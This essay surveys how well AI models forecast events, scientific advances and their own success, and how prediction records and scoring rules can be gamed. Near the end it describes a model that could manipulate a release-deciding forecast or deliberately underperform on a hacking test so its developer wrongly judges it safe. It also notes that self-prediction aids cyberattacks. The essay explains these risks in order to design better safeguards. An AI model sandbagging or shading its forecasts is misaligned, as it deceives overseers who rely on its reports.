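| Test | Version 2.1 of a private set of 200 tasks, with one attempt and at most $50 of computing per task |
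| Question | Will the developer's best model, released or not, complete at least 75% of the tasks by 30 June 2027? |
| Probability | 40% |
| Trend baseline | 15% |
| Grader | The outside organisation that runs the test, with a named panel for disputes |
| If the test changes | The grader uses version 2.1 anyway, and also reports the new version |
| Opening date | The model's release or 31 July 2027, whichever comes first |

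The baseline comes from past scores. Suppose the best model completed 20% of the tasks a year before the filing date, 33% six months before it, and 50% on the filing date. The odds of success doubled every six months, from 1:4 to 1:2 to 1:1. If that continues, they will be 2:1 at the deadline six months later, which means the best model would complete 67% of the tasks. If such extrapolations are typically off by about 8 percentage points, the chance of reaching 75% is about 15%.

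The developer's forecast of 40% means it expects faster progress than the trend implies. If its model reaches 75%, the developer's Brier score is 0.36 and the baseline's is 0.72. If the model falls short, they score 0.16 and 0.02. One result can't show whether the developer knew something useful, but a developer that did should beat the baseline over many entries. A developer that always copies the trend will get the same score as the baseline, and readers will learn nothing from its forecasts that they couldn't have worked out themselves.

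## Logging the predictions of AI models

AI models can also make the forecasts themselves. They can answer thousands of questions a day and have no clients or employers to impress. But a public record can't put pressure on a model the way it might on a columnist. A fixed model, one whose training is finished, doesn't retain its past Brier scores or act to protect its reputation. Given the same input, it will forecast in the same way whether or not anyone publishes the result.

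A record can still improve forecasts if people act on it. Developers can train the model further on questions whose answers are now known, and users can switch to a model with better scores. Someone can also include the model's past results in the prompt for each new question. Only switching models requires the record to be public.

### Models against top human forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores models on events that haven't happened yet. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the rest from databases of things like share prices. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst, and superforecasters had 0.081. Early in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap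 on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that models would match superforecasters that November.

They seem to have done so sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system came from the company Cassi AI.

The human forecasts in this comparison, though, date from July 2024, when superforecasters answered the questions once. The institute uses statistical adjustments to compare them with models that answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection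 is fair. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

ForecastBench also shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question, so a system can do fairly well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with those prices. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The scores below use ForecastBench's index, on which 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess (Epoch AI).

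| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price exactly | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, with the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Cassi AI and the superforecasters probably added information beyond the market price. Other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the tests, so it is reasonable to judge them without the correction for multiple comparisons. By that standard, both beat the price by more than luck would easily explain. Most other entries would have scored better by repeating the market price.

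Metaculus has more recent human forecasts. In its tournaments, a team of bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. The table gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
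|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap could easily be due to luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in an open Metaculus contest that summer, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of those agents.

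The results of these tournaments also depend heavily on which bots are counted. In the summer, the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points, but a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08. In the spring, Metaculus chose the ten by their scores on questions that the professionals didn't answer, so luck on those questions doesn't explain their later success.

### Forecasting scientific advances

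Skill at forecasting elections and share prices may not carry over to science. In May 2026, Wu, Lu and colleagues built a test from 4,760 scientific advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026 (*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*). They report how six models did on advances that came after each model's training data ended.

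In 79.2% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly picked which of four technical approaches worked. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, it was right only 49.1% of the time, while always answering no would have been right 57.03% of the time.

One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that certain compounds strengthen opioid painkillers in mice without worsening side effects. GPT-5.4 answered no, but researchers did show this. An altered version of the question was about similar compounds that don't strengthen the painkillers. GPT-5.4 answered yes, which counted as wrong in the test.

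The gap between 49.1% and 57.03% may exaggerate how badly GPT-5.4 did. Wu and colleagues corrected the models' scores for any general lean towards yes or no, and always answering no should score about 50% after such a correction. It is safer to conclude that GPT-5.4 did no better than chance. It is also hard to rule out that an altered finding had appeared somewhere. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the result applies only to GPT-5.4 and its contemporaries.

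All six models also tended to predict dates that were too late, by 9.5 months on average for GPT-5.4. Some of that error arises because the list of events includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster correctly expects breakthroughs of a certain kind to take three years on average, with some taking one year and others five. If a test includes only those that arrived within two years, her forecast will look too late every time.

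### Forecasting their own success

Developers and users also want to know whether a model can do a job before they assign it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model was overconfident, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, except within Anthropic's Claude family.

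Later studies found the same problem on harder work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 large coding tasks. One copy of a model read the code and estimated the chance of success, and another copy did the work. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models with a much larger one, GLM-5.2, on 100 tasks done by typing commands into a computer. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a leading model's forecasts of whether it could resolve 87 open geometry conjectures it had chosen itself.

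| Study | Model | Average forecast | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% |
| Suvarna and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | about 86% | 73% |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B (small) | about 80% | 42% |
| *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* | A leading model | 61.7% | 10.3% |

The model solved nine open conjectures, which is impressive, but its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. The forecasts were still useful for ranking the conjectures. The model solved 3 of the 9 it rated highest, to which it gave chances of about 83% on average, and only 3 of the 61 to which it gave less than 70%. A mathematician with time to check only a few proofs could sensibly start with the nine it rated highest, as long as she didn't expect seven or eight of them to be correct,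 as the forecasts implied.

Models don't seem this overconfident about everything. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in the probabilities that seven model versions gave for football results. Perhaps that's because a model's training data contains many football results but little about how often that particular model succeeds. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) also found that a model's rating of its own skill, based on a description of the task, is a comparatively unreliable guide to its actual skill.

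A ledger can supply the missing success rate. GLM-5.2's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), and forecasting its actual success rate of 73% every time would have scored about 0.20. The small Qwen model scored 0.40, and forecasting its own actual success rate every time would have scored about 0.24.

Showing a model its past results works less reliably. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine jobs in a row, keeping earlier jobs and their results in the model's input. Each job paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the model had a 50% chance of being able to do it. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. Even the models that improved did so mostly by accepting fewer jobs, not by choosing better ones, and all of them still forecast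 success more than half the time.

People can also correct the forecasts afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual success rates. When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished work, its calibration error was 0.42, and a standard statistical adjustment cut it to 0.01. But the adjusted forecasts were still poor at separating good work from bad, because the adjustment mainly replaced high probabilities with ones near the average success rate of 35%.

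AI models that are better at predicting their own performance also pose a risk. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed cyberattack can lead to detection, so an AI agent that can predict which of its attacks will fail is more useful to a criminal.

### Training on resolved questions

To train a model to forecast, the developer gives it questions whose answers are known, scores its forecasts with a proper scoring rule, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring forecasts more likely. This works even if the model has no desire to score well.

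*Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes training a small open model on about 2,100 resolved questions, using a measure based on the Brier score. The trained model slightly outperformed every leading model in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. Anthropic has since released stronger models. Training reduced the small model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. It also raised the share of questions the model answered from 79% to almost all, so some of the overall gain may have come from answering more questions.

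*Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) reports a similar result on a narrower subject. A model trained on past disruptions had a Brier score of 0.0791 and a skill score of 16.9%, and beat both its untrained version and a leading general model. The Brier score is low mostly because disruptions were rare, so the skill score is more informative.

In these studies, researchers can run the same model on the same questions with and without the training, so neither dropouts nor the removal of weak forecasters can explain the improvement, as they might in most research on human forecasters. Researchers can't make the same comparison with a person, who would remember the feedback from the first round.

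### Leaks, versions and prompts

A model's record can be misleading even if nobody edits it. The most obvious danger is leakage, which happens when the model has access to the answer. Researchers often test models on past events to avoid waiting for new ones, but the model's training data may include the outcome, or a web search may turn up an article written after the event.

A little leakage can matter when scores are close. The Metaculus review *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that had a Brier score of 0.108 on old ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. If the system was no better than the superforecasters, leaks that gave it perfect scores on 3% of the questions would have lowered its average from 0.111 to 0.108.

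A model's training data may include the outcomes it is asked to predict, but this leak doesn't always make it more accurate. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was right about 50% of the time on advances from before its training data ended and 49.1% of the time on later ones. Still, the only sure way to prevent leaks is to record the forecast before the event, as ForecastBench and Metaculus do.

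Developers may change a model without changing the name that users see, so a good record from January may not describe the system that has that name in June. A ledger needs to include the model's version, how much reasoning it does and which news search it uses, as the name of the Metaculus bot "metac-gpt-5-1-high+asknews" does. In the spring tournament, GPT-5.2 averaged 8.62 points with its reasoning set to high and 6.47 without that setting. The difference could be luck, but readers could check it only because Metaculus listed the two separately.

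The wording of a prompt can change a model's forecast. Kaddour and colleagues asked a model to review a proposed fix to a library website's code, and it gave the fix an 85% chance of being correct. When they told it to look for bugs first, it gave 25%. The fix was wrong. A developer could try several prompts and publish only the forecast it liked best, so each ledger entry should include the full prompt, with any market price or other forecast the prompt contained, and a rule for combining repeated answers.

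Developers can also enter many systems and advertise the best one. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above superforecasters on an early leaderboard in March 2026, but three had dropped below them by April as more questions resolved.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A proper score rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts the probability of a bank run. If the forecast is high, readers withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely.

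Suppose readers react to an AI's prediction, so that when it reports a probability p, the true chance of the event becomes 0.1 + 0.6p. The only report that matches the resulting chance is 25%, because 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a report a fixed point and treat it as the standard of honesty, but it doesn't get the best Brier score.

| Report | True chance after the report | Expected Brier score |
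|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

A report of 0% is off by 10 percentage points, which adds 0.01 to the expected score. But reporting 0% makes the outcome easier to predict, which cuts the part of the score due to luck from 0.1875 to 0.09. An AI trained to get the lowest expected score would therefore learn to report 0%.

In this example the false report at least makes a bank run less likely. Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a bank for which 10%, 60% and 90% chances of a run are all fixed points. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better, so a forecaster does just as well by reporting a 90% chance of a run as by reporting a 10% chance.

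A different scoring rule can help with yes-or-no questions. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in one model of the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if there is a known limit to how strongly the forecast affects the event, some rule will make the best report as close to honest as the designer likes. But such rules must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. For example, a human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee a nearly honest report.

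Changing the training may work better. The developer can treat each past outcome as settled and reward the AI only for matching it, not for having influenced it. In the example, if the AI starts by reporting 0%, runs happen 10% of the time, so training moves its forecast to 10%. That raises the true chance to 16%, so the forecast moves to 16%, then to 19.6%, and approaches 25%.

### When a forecast decides a model's release

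A model's forecast of its own abilities could directly affect the outcome if the developer uses it to decide whether to release the model. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of causing a serious security breach if released, and its developer will cancel the release if the model's forecast is above 10%.

Suppose a release has a 20% chance of causing a breach, and the developer cancels it if a model predicts a chance above 10%. If the model predicts 20%, the developer cancels, no breach happens, and the Brier score is 0.04 (lower is better). A prediction of 11% also leads to cancellation and scores 0.012. If the model predicts 10%, the developer goes ahead, and the expected score is 0.17. No prediction can be right, because the true chance becomes zero if the prediction is above 10% and stays at 20% otherwise. A model trained on this score would learn to predict just over 10% whether the risk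 of going ahead was 20% or 90%.

The developer could instead ask for the chance of a breach if it releases the model. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies how to score conditional forecasts. But if the developer cancels the release, nobody learns whether the forecast was right, so the ledger would contain results only for models that had forecast low risks. The developer would do better to ask about a test that will happen regardless, such as whether the model can solve half of a set of hacking challenges on a sealed computer.

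The model could still influence that test by doing badly on purpose. A model that predicts it has no chance of success and then fails gets a perfect Brier score, and its developer may wrongly conclude that it is safe to release. Kaddour and colleagues had one copy make the forecast and another take the test, which keeps the second copy from matching its performance to a forecast it has seen. Two copies of the same model may still behave alike, so testers should also make several serious attempts to draw out the ability, including extra training, and score the forecast against the best result.

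Overconfidence would cause the opposite problem. If Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts were as confident for hacking as they were for coding, it would give itself a chance near 99% of passing almost any hacking test, and a developer relying on those forecasts would hold back models that couldn't do the hacking at all.
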